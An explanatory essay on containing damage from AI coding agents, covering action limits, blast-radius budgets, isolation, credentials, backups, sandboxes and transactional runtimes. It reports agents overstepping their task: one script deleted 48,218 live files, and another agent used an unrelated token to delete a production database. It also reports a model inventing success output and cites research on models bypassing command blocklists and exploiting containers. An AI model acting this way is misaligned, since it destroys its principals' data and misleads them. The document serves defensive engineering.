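AI coding tools have made the question more pressing. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and over 100 hours of qualitative data. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work. AI use was linked to higher throughput, after being linked to lower throughput the year before. It was still linked to unstable software, and the DORA report states that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability".

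DORA calls small batches a critical countermeasure to that instability, but the research its guide cites is about other outcomes. Small batches strengthened AI's positive effect on product performance and helped turn its neutral effect on organisational friction into a benefit. These are associations from surveys, and teams that work in small batches may be better run in other ways. The results support the general direction of the shop's calculation but can't supply its numbers, because an agent can do a week's worth of damage in a minute. DORA's batches are hours or days of programming, and it considers a batch too big if it takes more than a week to complete and check.

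Two of DORA's warnings also apply well to agents. The first is that some teams divide their work into small pieces but regroup them before testing or release, which delays the feedback again. The shop would make the same mistake if its agent handled one order per turn but nobody looked until all 20 were finished, because the 60 calls would still be one batch. The second is that a small piece of machine-written code may take more effort per line to review than human-written code, so a team that estimates its reviewing time from its colleagues' work may underestimate it.

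### One command, 48,218 deleted files

All these calculations count calls or orders, but a single call can have thousands of effects. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which the developer later deleted. The agent had finished most of its other tasks successfully, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

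The fullest account is a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, whose title begins with the agent's admission, "I broke something". The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions in place but followed them and erased the contents of the real project.

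The script logged 55,550 deletions. The agent meant to delete 7,332 of these files, which were in the old mirror. The developer identified the other 48,218 as live files. The script also damaged the folder that held the project's version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer to stop and read its message. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

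Even a limit of one call between checks would not have helped here, because the runtime received a single request to run a script, and that script did all the damage. The agent could not correct itself along the way because it received no results until the script ended. The same problem can arise whenever a model writes a program that calls tools in a loop, or sends a database one command that changes every row.

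The batch therefore has to be measured by its effects, and something has to count them where they happen. For files, the operating system or a sandbox could do the counting. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files a command can reach, but Antipov points out that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. A simpler precaution is to make the script list its targets before it deletes anything. Here the list would have been more than seven times as long as a list of the mirror's own files, which is a good reason to stop.

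### Limits on effects, money and speed

A runtime can enforce at least three kinds of limit without understanding the task.

A limit on the *number of effects* stops a runaway process. The shop expects 20 refunds, so the runtime can block the twenty-first. A limit of 8,000 deletions, slightly more than the mirror's 7,332 files, would have stopped the cleanup script after about a seventh of its deletions. At least 668 of the deleted files would still have been live, and possibly many more, depending on the order in which the script went through the folders.

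A limit on *money* helps when actions differ in the size of their effects. One mistaken $5,000 refund costs as much as fifty $100 refunds. If the recalled goods sold for $2,000 altogether, the shop might allow $2,100 in refunds and have a person decide on anything beyond that.

Limiting how fast an agent acts gives people time to react. The script deleted about 470 live files per second, so a developer who took 30 seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 14,000 files. At ten per second, the loss would have been 300. An unattended agent needs a limit on its total number of actions, because a slow script eventually deletes as much as a fast one if nobody is watching.

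None of the three limits would catch the misread product code. The shop would make 20 refunds, for about the expected amount, at a normal speed, and two of them would go to the wrong customers. These limits stop the agent from doing too much, but the shop still needs to check whether it is doing the right thing.

The runtime also has to count correctly. Suppose $100 of the refund budget remains, and four subagents each request a $100 refund. If the runtime approves all four before it records any, the shop overspends by $300. The runtime should check the budget and subtract the amount in one step that no other call can interrupt, before it sends the refund. A refund that times out then counts as spent, which is the safer assumption when nobody knows whether it went through.

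### A budget for blast radius

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines several such limits into a formal scheme for agents that delegate work to other agents. A person starts the task and authorises a main agent, which may authorise subagents, and so on down a chain. A gateway outside the models checks each tool call against a budget that the agents cannot change. The budget has six ceilings, which cover:

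- the number of times agents may pass on their authority
- the cumulative blast radius
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations of actions across different domains
- computing cost

In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker tried to make three transfers under a limit of two, and the gateway blocked the attempt.

To limit the blast radius, whoever deploys the system gives each resource *r* a damage score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. Let *Rᵢ* be the set of resources that agent *i* in the chain may use, *Bᵢ* its ceiling, and *Uᵢ* the amount already used. Muruaga defines the agent's maximal blast radius as

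{*r* in *Rᵢ* : blast(*r*) ≤ *Bᵢ* − *Uᵢ*},

which is the set of permitted resources whose scores still fit within the remaining budget. For example, sending an external email has a score of 0.78 in Muruaga's illustrative table. By default, each agent passes on 70% of its ceiling. If the main agent starts with a ceiling of 1, it can send an email, but its subagent has a ceiling of at most 0.7 and can't.

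Muruaga's theorem is that this set never grows along the chain. A subagent's permissions are always a subset of those of the agent that created it. Its ceiling is no higher, and it inherits everything already spent, so its remaining budget is no larger. Any resource that fits within the subagent's remaining budget also fits within its creator's. If an attacker takes over a subagent, the damage therefore stays within the limits for that position in the chain. The theorem requires the deployer to use the same scores throughout the chain. The set can stay the same size at every step, and it shrinks only if the deployer lowers the permissions or the ceilings.

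This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of blast radius. It covers the resources an agent could touch next, and the budget limits the sum of their scores. Whether that sum matches real damage depends on how the resources are scored, which is set by a formula with adjustable weights. By default, 40% of a score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% how irreversible the effect is, and 20% how sensitive the data are. An entry in one user's calendar scores 0.14, while a production database scores 0.88, only slightly more than the email.

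Adding up such scores can give odd results. If each email uses up its full score, 20 emails to customers need a budget of 15.6, which would also cover 17 operations on the production database. A shop would probably much rather send 20 emails than risk 17 mistakes in that database. Separate permissions and the separate ceiling on irreversible effects reduce the problem, but a single total shouldn't be the only limit. The scores are also set per resource, and Muruaga's system does not check the details of a call, so a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund would use the same amount of the budget. A script that deletes 48,218 files would likewise count once, unless each deletion passed through the gateway.

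The evidence for the scheme is still limited to tests. All 99 of Muruaga's delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, gave the expected result. The other benchmarks are synthetic too, there are no data from real deployments, and nobody has checked the proofs by machine. The full set of checks, which covers much more than the budget, took under a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle laptop, which is fast enough for a runtime to check every call. But the checks interfered with legitimate work. On 949 test cases, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the system refused those actions outright.

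The theorem compares each agent with the one above it, but does not cover the combined total for subagents working in parallel. Suppose the shop's main agent has four subagents, each with a ceiling set at 70% of the main agent's. If each keeps its own count, their combined total could reach 2.8 times the main agent's ceiling. To prevent this, the four need a shared counter for the whole recall as well as their individual limits.

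## Separating batches so that a failure stays in one part

A budget limits how much an agent can do, but it doesn't control where the damage spreads. If the shop's four subagents share one refund counter, a subagent stuck in a loop can use up the whole allowance and leave the other three unable to refund anyone. The shop can prevent this by dividing what its agents share, including network connections, access tokens and backups, so that a fault in one part is less likely to reach the rest.

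### Separate pools for separate services

Programs often keep a *connection pool*, a fixed number of open network connections that requests borrow and return. *Bulkhead pattern*, part of Microsoft's guidance for software architects, explains how one failing service can exhaust the pool. A request to a service that has stopped responding holds its connection while it waits. Further requests to that service take the remaining connections, until the program can't reach the healthy services either. A program can also run out of threads, the separate lines of execution in which it handles requests, in the same way. Microsoft recommends giving each service its own pool.

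Suppose the shop's runtime shares 12 connections among the order database, the payment service and the email server. If the payment service hangs, 12 refund calls can block everything, including work for customers unaffected by the recall. If each service has its own four connections, the stuck refunds hold only four and the other eight keep working. The drawback is that refunds can never use more than four connections, even when the other eight are idle. Microsoft advises against the pattern when a project can't accept this waste or doesn't need the added complexity.

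Nygard calls the principle behind separating batches "damage containment" in *Release It!*. Its most common form is physical redundancy. With four independent servers, a hardware fault in one can't affect the other three.

But separate pools help only if the healthy services are worth running without the failed one. In the recall, the email pool would keep sending messages telling 20 customers that their money is on its way while the refunds are stalled. Pools protect the shop's unrelated work from the recall, but within the recall it makes more sense to divide the work by order and keep each order's three calls together.

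### Cells and shuffle sharding

A *cell* applies the same principle to a whole system. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes a cell as a complete copy of a system that handles some of the requests and shares no data with the other copies. If ten cells split 100 requests evenly and one cell fails, the other 90 requests go through as usual. A company can group its existing servers into cells, but AWS still lists drawbacks, including higher infrastructure costs and the need for specialised tools to run many copies.

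AWS recommends dividing the work along its natural boundaries so that few requests involve more than one cell, and warns that dependencies between cells can quickly cancel the benefit. The recall divides naturally by order, so each of the four subagents could handle five orders in its own cell. If one subagent corrupts its work, the shop has to inspect five orders instead of 20.

All the cells still share a router that decides which cell gets each request, so AWS recommends keeping it as simple as possible, without complex business logic. Agent systems tend to make this step complex. The main agent reads the recall notice, works out which orders it affects and writes instructions for the subagents. If the main agent misreads the product code, the mistake reaches every cell, however well the shop has separated them. An ordinary program could divide the list of orders among the subagents, which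 would leave the main agent with less to get wrong. The shop would still have to check that the list is correct.

*Shuffle sharding* gets more isolation from the same machines by letting the partitions overlap. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* starts with eight workers, which could be servers, queues or databases. Without partitions, a request that crashes any worker that handles it can bring down all eight, because the surviving workers take over the request in turn. Dividing the workers into four fixed pairs limits the damage to one pair and a quarter of the customers.

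With shuffle sharding, each customer gets a pair drawn from all eight workers. There are (8 × 7)/2 = 28 possible pairs. If one customer's requests crash both of its workers, another customer with a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 28 chance of relying on the same two, a 12 in 28 chance of sharing exactly one, and a 15 in 28 chance of sharing neither. So the share of customers who lose all service falls from 25% to about 3.6%.

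The number of possible combinations grows quickly as servers are added. Amazon's Route 53, which translates domain names into network addresses, assigns each customer domain four of 2,048 virtual servers. That gives about 730 billion combinations, enough for AWS to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

Customers who share one worker with the faulty customer stay in service only if their requests can move to their other worker, for example through a retry. Route 53 can do this easily because looking up an address twice does no harm. An agent's refund may already have gone through when its worker crashes, so a retry on the other worker could issue the refund twice. Shuffle sharding therefore suits lookups and idempotent calls. AWS also notes that it is trickier for components that store data.

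### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held its customers' live data. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described how it happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's separate testing environment. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. According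 to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. (An explanation that a model produces afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted.)

On Saturday, drivers arrived to pick up cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

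Railway restored the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. The chief executive counted the 30 minutes from when his team connected with Crane.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all its data back. The deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable", he wrote, and Railway also keeps offsite copies of every customer's data in case of disaster. He did not say which of these Railway used for the recovery. Either way, PocketOS recovered because Railway had a copy that Crane could not see and did not know he could count on.

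Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway then extended the delay to requests from programs, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Abdelwahab added that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

PocketOS needed a partition between the staging task and the production data, and another between the data and its backups. Smaller batches would not have prevented the loss, because the agent needed only one call to cause it and a check after every call would have come too late. Deletion limits, which might have stopped the script in the 48,218-file case, would have helped only if the limit for production volumes had been zero.

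### Credentials

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited authority. Crane wrote that every Railway token has blanket authority. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers narrower tokens and that this one had the widest scope, covering the whole account. He conceded that the token creation process did not make it obvious which kind to choose. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes a project token, which works in only one environment of one project.

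A project token for staging should therefore have failed against a production volume. But the token the agent found was for managing domains. If those domains included the live service's address, the token had to work in production, and a project token for production might also have deleted the volume. A token limited to domain changes would have been safer, but Railway apparently restricts tokens by where they work, not by what they can do. In August 2026, a user asked on Railway's forum for read-only access for an agent (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*), and the accepted answer was that no read-only token exists.

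The surest way to isolate the agent would have been to keep the domain token where it couldn't read it. If PocketOS had run the agent in a sandbox with only the staging files and a staging credential, the token's permissions would not have mattered.

Railway's own MCP server uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but these prevent an agent from going rogue only if it has no other way in. Abdelwahab recommends the server and writes that an agent can't go rogue with these limits. The PocketOS agent found another way in, and any agent that can run commands could do the same with an old token left on the disk.

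The agent at PocketOS exceeded its task while trying to be useful, not because it was under attack. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites measurements in which agents took benign but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the survey's papers on access control addresses such actions, though one, PORTICO, limits how long an agent holds a permission by revoking it as soon as the subtask that needed it ends.

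Narrow credentials take time to create, renew and revoke, and an agent without a permission it needs will stop and ask. Many outside services also don't offer tokens as narrow as a task requires. The shop's payment company, for example, is unlikely to issue a token that covers only five orders. The runtime can instead hold the payment key and forward a subagent's refund only if the order is one of that subagent's five. The runtime then becomes a shared component, like AWS's router, and a mistake in its list of orders affects every subagent.

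### Backups

Before the incident, Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all of that volume's backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a later guide to protecting a common type of database, repeats the warning. If someone deletes the volume, only copies that the customer has exported elsewhere survive. The 48-hour delay gives customers time to notice, but a volume that someone deletes on a Friday afternoon is permanently gone on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone is back at work.

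Exported copies are cheap to store. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month, so 30 daily copies of a 100-gigabyte database would cost $45 a month. A restored copy may still be up to a day old. Railway advises customers to practise restoring a copy and record how long it takes.

An agent can delete an exported copy if it has credentials that allow it. Under Railway's instructions, the customer creates storage for the exports inside the customer's project, although storage outside Railway is also an option. An agent with an account-wide token like the one at PocketOS could probably delete exports kept in the project. It would be safer to put the exports in a separate account and give the export program permission to add copies but not remove them.

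Even a well-separated backup contains any errors that were in the data when it was made. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If an agent changes prices in a shop's database and nobody notices for four months, every remaining backup will contain the wrong prices.

### Quotas and live data

Outside services often limit how many requests a customer may send. Suppose the shop's payment company accepts 100 requests a minute. A subagent that keeps retrying a failed refund could use all 100, stopping the other subagents and preventing customers from paying at the checkout. The shop could give each of the four subagents 10 requests a minute and reserve 60 for the checkout. The recall would then run more slowly than the payment company allows, even when the checkout is quiet. The payment company counts requests for the whole account,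 so these separate limits work only if every program sends its requests through the shop's own request counter. An old script that contacts the payment company directly would bypass it.

For live data, the database can restrict each subagent to the rows for its own five orders. This makes some legitimate work harder, such as noticing that the same customer has orders in two groups and should get one email instead of two. It also doesn't protect shared tables, such as the product catalogue, where one wrong entry affects every group.

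### Sandboxes and private copies of files

Files are the easiest resource to copy. Programmers who use the version-control system Git can give each agent its own *worktree*, a separate working folder for the same project. If an agent wrecks its folder, the others stay intact. But a worktree contains only files, so deleting it doesn't remove software the agent installed elsewhere or stop a program it started.

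*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to save and restore an agent's environment. The figures for the last three systems are averages from the paper's tests, and the others are typical ranges.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores files | Restores running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Yes | No |
| Copying the whole folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes | No |
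| Saving and restarting a Docker container | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Yes | Yes |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters because a program keeps part of its state in memory. If the runtime restores the files but leaves the program running, the program may act on file contents that no longer exist. The alternative is to restart everything and repeat the agent's earlier actions. In tests by Dong and colleagues, this took 14.2 seconds per restore. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and the rest was spent restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and repeating its actions.

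DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. In the paper's bug-fixing tasks, an average step changed about 0.005% of the stored files and 12.2% of the memory. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer and puts an empty, writable layer on top to collect later changes. To go back, it switches to an earlier set of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the running program and starts a new one from that copy. The two share memory until one changes something. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's next output, so saving adds no delay. On tasks where the agent repeatedly backtracked to try other solutions, saving and restoring took 1–2% of the total time, compared with 39–51% for the other systems.

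At that speed, a runtime can save the environment before every call, even in a long batch. If a later check finds an error in the fortieth call, the runtime can restore the environment to its state after the thirty-ninth.

However, a snapshot covers only what is inside the sandbox. DeltaBox could have restored every file on the machine where the PocketOS agent was working, but the database at Railway would still have been gone. A sandbox therefore also has to control what the agent can do outside it, by limiting network access and credentials.

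Sandboxes can also fail. Rashidi's survey includes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses in containers, a common type of sandbox. It also covers a sandbox that wraps an agent's actions in reversible transactions. Its designers report that in their own tests it stopped 100% of high-risk commands and rolled back successfully every time, but protection that works in a test may be easy to get around elsewhere. In another surveyed project, a language model looked for ways past 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

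Strict isolation may also slow an agent down. IsolateGPT, which lets third-party components interact only through defined interfaces, slowed most test queries by less than 30%. Rashidi notes that researchers almost never compare isolation and access-control systems on the same benchmark, so there is little basis for judging whether a 30% slowdown is reasonable.

Database branches give agents private copies of data in a similar way. A branch typically starts by sharing the original's stored data and stores only the differences. Railway's point-in-time recovery instead uses backups and a log of later changes to create a second database, which matches the original at any chosen moment in roughly the past four weeks. The original stays in service. Railway charges for storage and network traffic but not for the recovery feature itself. The shop's agent could rehearse its 20 record changes on such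 a copy, but the copy would contain real customers' names and addresses, so the shop would have to protect it as carefully as the original.

### Memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks, and these can carry a mistake from one batch to the next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw and similar agents, which run on users' own machines. When a new task arrives, the runtime retrieves relevant notes and adds them to the model's instructions. If the shop's agent misreads the product code and records that all products with this code are dangerous, it may repeat the error next month, even if the shop has reversed every refund.

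The shop can give each subagent its own notes, delete them when the batch ends, and let only checked notes into the shared memory. The subagents then learn less from one another. If one discovers that orders paid by gift voucher need a different refund call, the other three have to find this out themselves.

Separate notes also don't separate the data within a single agent's context. Pirch and colleagues tested four such agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted data in the same context. A customer's comment on an order therefore reaches the model alongside the shop's instructions. In all four, the software enforced file permissions at the same privilege level it used to process incoming text, so an attacker who took over the processing might also get past the permissions. Even well-separated subagents have to report back to the main agent, so a false statement in one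 report can still spread to the rest.

### Conflicts that wait until merging

Private copies keep agents from interfering with each other while they work, but the shop eventually has to combine the results. Conflicts appear then, unless the agents changed unrelated things.

Git detects a conflict when two agents edit the same lines of a file, but not when they make incompatible edits in different places. Suppose one agent renames a function from `refund_order` to `refund_payment` and updates every existing use, while another adds a new file that calls `refund_order`. Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the new file fails when it runs.

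Data errors can be harder to notice. Suppose the shop has 40 replacement products and two subagents work on separate copies of the stock record. Each reserves 30 for its customers and records that 10 are left. Both results look correct, and when the shop copies them back, the stock record lists 10 products left, even though the shop has promised 60 and owns only 40. If the subagents had shared the original record and locked it while reserving stock, the second would have seen that only 10 remained.

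Adding agents also creates many more possible conflicts, because any two may clash. Four subagents form six pairs, while 100 form 4,950. If each pair has a 2% chance of a conflict (an illustrative figure), the shop can expect 0.12 conflicts with four subagents and 99 with 100. Private copies need few resources, so it is easy to start 100 agents, but someone still has to reconcile their work.

The original may also change while a subagent works on its copy. If a subagent copies a customer's record at 9:00, the customer changes the delivery address at 9:20, and the shop copies the whole record back at 10:00, the old address replaces the new one. Copying back only the fields that the subagent changed avoids this particular error.

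PocketOS had a similar problem after its first recovery. Customers who had signed up during the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe still had them on record and kept billing them. Crane expected reconciling the two sets of records to take weeks. On Sunday, Railway recovered the full database up to Friday afternoon, so PocketOS presumably had to add whatever its customers had entered over the weekend into the three-month-old copy.

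## Ordering the calls in a batch and holding back irreversible ones

Separate pools, credentials and copies can keep a fault in one subagent's batch from affecting the others, but the calls within a batch still affect each other. If the shop's agent requests the record change, the refund and the email for an order in a single turn, the email may go out before the refund starts, and the refund may then fail. The runtime can prevent this by controlling the order of the calls and holding the email until the calls it depends on have succeeded.

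### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic lets the developer decide the order in which a turn's calls run. It advises that independent reads are usually safe to run in parallel, while calls with side effects, shared state or ordering requirements might be better run one after another. The developer must return a result for every call. If the runtime skipped a call, the result is an error with a short explanation, such as "Not executed: the preceding write_file call failed."

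Anthropic is stricter about its tools for operating a computer or a browser. If Claude requests several actions together, the runtime must run them in order and stop at the first failure. A click usually depends on the screen the previous click produced, so if the runtime continued after a failure, Claude could click the wrong button.

OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls. They must execute each call and return its result with the matching identifier. The sample code runs the calls one after another. Developers can limit the model to one call per turn. OpenAI's built-in tools can't be part of a parallel batch.

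OpenAI's advice on designing tools includes combining functions that the model always calls in sequence, which would also prevent ordering problems. The shop could replace its three tools with one, `cancel_recalled_order`, whose code changes the record, issues the refund and then sends the email. The model would make 20 calls instead of 60, and it couldn't announce a refund before making it. OpenAI also recommends filling in known arguments with code, so the model wouldn't need to copy the refund amount. However, developers can only combine calls if they foresee the sequence.

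OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* is a guide to programs that a model writes to call its tools. Its sample instructions tell the model not to perform actions with side effects in these programs, and to ask for approval with a direct call before changing any inventory. A model might not follow these instructions, so the runtime should also block programs from making calls with side effects.

### Whether to stop at the first error

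When one of several parallel calls fails, the runtime can cancel the others or let them finish. Claude Code used to cancel them, so if one of five edits to different files failed, the other four returned the message "Sibling tool call errored". Users complained that the agent then had to reread files and repeat valid edits. *Sibling Tool Call Errored Cascades from One Failed Tool in a Batch*, an advice page from the open-source agent project gptme, recommends finding the call with a real error and retrying only that one.

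An independent user, yurukusa (2026), described a worse consequence, in which cancelled calls sometimes came back empty and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes invented output that looked like success. This is weak evidence, but it illustrates why the model needs an explicit result for a call that never ran.

Anthropic has since changed this behaviour for shell commands. By early May 2026, a failed read-only command no longer cancelled the other calls, according to release notes reposted by Matins (2026). Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (2026) reports that version 2.1.161 then stopped failed commands in Bash, a common command-line shell, from cancelling other calls. claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.161* dates the release to 2 June. Both changes concern shell commands, but users had also complained about failed edits.

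For the recall, the runtime should not issue a refund if the record change failed, or send the email if the refund failed, but it should usually continue with the other 19 orders. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of failing and the runtime makes the 60 calls in sequence. Stopping the whole batch at the first failure would leave an average of about 15 calls unmade, while skipping only the remaining calls for the same order would leave fewer than one.

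Some errors should still stop the whole batch. If the payment service rejects one customer's card, the other refunds can continue. But if the database shows that an order doesn't contain the recalled product, the agent's list is probably wrong, and the runtime should pause the other orders until someone has checked the list. Cancelling works reliably only for calls that haven't started. A refund request that has already reached the payment service may go through even if the runtime reports it as cancelled.

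### Information that changes while the agent is thinking

A call can also run without an error and still be wrong because the data changed after the agent last read it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. While it does so, the user moves the trip to 21 June. The agent books the flight for 14 June, and the system reports no error.

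Khan calls this *stale generation* and defines it by the order of three events. Agent *i* reads a value, agent *j* replaces it with a different one, and agent *i* then writes its own result:

read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*.

Databases have the same problem, but a transaction usually holds a lock or a snapshot only briefly. A model may run for seconds or minutes between its read and its write, which gives other agents much longer to interfere.

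How often this happens depends mainly on whether agents share data they can change. Khan ran a detector on 600 recorded sessions from existing multi-agent systems and found no cases, but few of those sessions had agents reading and then writing shared data. In a test scenario where three agents used a common workspace, 90 of 100 sessions contained at least one case. Five scenarios without shared data produced none in 500 sessions.

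A stale read doesn't always change an agent's decision. Khan took cases where an agent had read a field before another agent filled it in, and asked the model to decide again with the later value. The decision changed in all 43 cases where agents were reviewing a shared document, in 18 of 33 where they were resolving support tickets, and in none of the 100 where they were writing a definition of their own. A runtime that rejects every stale read will therefore discard some good work.

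### Effects that land in the wrong order

Calls from a single agent can also interfere with each other. Khan tested this in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. Its standard component for running tools starts all the calls from a turn together, and each takes effect when it finishes, so the fastest call takes effect first even if that isn't the intended order.

The test used five tools for launching a database: create it, set up its structure, load reference data, build a search index, and send it live traffic. The prompt described the task and the tools but didn't ask for parallel calls. GPT-4o mini requested several calls together in all 30 of its turns, and the calls took effect in the wrong order in 22. Llama 3.2 requested several together in only three of 30 turns, and the order was wrong in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one call at a time in all 60 of its turns, so the problem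 never arose. Altogether, 24 of the 33 batches took effect in the wrong order, and in some of these the system sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet.

When Khan gave every tool the same delay, the reorderings disappeared, which confirms that differences in speed caused them. LangGraph lists the results in the order of the requests, so a developer reading the conversation record would have seen the correct sequence in all 33 batches.

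Khan then changed the component to start each call only after the previous one had finished. It then reordered no calls in the same 33 batches. This follows from the design, since a call that hasn't started can't overtake another.

Khan used timers with invented delays in place of real tools and tested only one framework with small models, so 24 in 33 is not an estimate of how often the fault happens in practice. The test does establish that a widely used component allowed the fault, and that whether it occurred depended on how the model behaved. A shop that switched models could start sending emails before refunds without changing its own code.

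Running calls in sequence takes longer. If each of the shop's 60 calls takes one second, running them all in sequence takes a minute. If the runtime keeps the three calls for each order in sequence but handles the 20 orders in parallel, the batch takes three seconds. The sequence also has to be right. If the model lists the email first, the runtime will send it first, and the email can't be recalled if a later call fails.

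### How Atomix settles a batch

Atomix, the runtime built by Mohammadi and colleagues, separates running a call from making its effects final. A transaction in Atomix is the smallest group of calls that must succeed or fail together. In the recall, that is the three calls for one order. The runtime handles each transaction in five steps:

1. **Record.** As the agent makes its calls, each tool's adapter notes which resources the call reads, their current version numbers, and what the call may change. Reversible calls run at once. The runtime holds irreversible calls and tells the agent that they are queued.
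2. **Seal.** When every call has returned, joined the queue or been cancelled, the software that coordinates the agents closes the transaction. If a call tries to add an effect after that, the runtime aborts the transaction.
3. **Wait.** The transaction waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished.
4. **Check.** The runtime compares the version numbers from step 1 with the current ones. If another transaction has changed something that this one read, the runtime aborts it and schedules a retry. The developer can add a further check here, such as a rule or a person's approval.
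5. **Commit or abort.** On commit, the runtime releases the held calls and accepts the others as final. On abort, it discards the held calls and runs compensating actions for the others, in reverse order.

The wait in step 3 relies on numbering. Atomix numbers reads and effects in sequence, and a transaction *T* takes the highest number among its own, *e*(*T*). Each resource *r* has a marker, called its *frontier*. The coordinating software moves the frontier up to a number only when every transaction with a lower number that uses *r* has finished. *T* may commit when

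frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* reads or changes.

Sealing has to come before the wait, or a late call could use a resource whose frontier nobody had checked. The version check is also necessary because the earlier work may have changed the record the agent based its decision on. Each resource has its own frontier, so a delay on one order doesn't hold up the others.

### The recall, one order at a time

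Suppose the agent starts on order 7. It reads the order at version 3, marks it as cancelled and refunds the card. Both changes take effect immediately because the shop has classed them as reversible, although reversing the refund has a cost. The email to the customer is held in a queue. The coordinating software seals the transaction, finds no earlier work on order 7, and confirms that the order is still at version 3. The runtime then commits the transaction, and the customer gets the email after the refund has gone through.

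If the payment service stops responding at the twelfth refund, the first 11 orders have already committed. The other nine abort, so the runtime restores their records and discards their emails. Only the 11 customers with confirmed refunds receive an email, whereas in the original version of this failure all 20 were promised money. The twelfth refund may have gone through, but a retry with the same *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request, can avoid paying twice.

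Another agent may be working on the same orders. Suppose a customer-service agent is swapping the recalled product in order 15 for a safe one when the recall agent reads the order. The recall transaction has to wait for the swap to finish, then aborts because the order has changed from version 3 to version 4. On the retry, the recall agent finds that order 15 no longer contains the product and leaves it alone.

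This last case also shows a weakness, because the refund for order 15 ran before the check. The shop has to charge the customer again, and the customer may have seen the money arrive. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this weakness so that their approach can work with unmodified outside services. The shop could avoid it by holding refunds until commit as well, but then each transaction would contain two held calls, which causes a different problem.

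### Tests with failing tools

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with simplified versions of older methods, all built into the same test program. The table gives results from three experiments. In the combined test, a run counted as clean if it had no conflicting or outdated changes, no duplicate effects and no confirmation sent in error.

| Method | How it works | Clean task success, 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Clean runs in combined test, 10% faults | Clean runs in combined test, 30% faults |
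|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Holds irreversible calls and waits for earlier work | 57% | 0 | 84% | 65% |
| Checkpoint replay | Restores the agent's saved state and runs the calls again | 53% | 200 | 63% | 25% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | Makes a tentative change, then confirms or cancels it | 3% | 0 | 79% | 63% |
| Optimistic check | Rejects a change if the data have changed since the read | 7% | Not tested | 82% | 62% |
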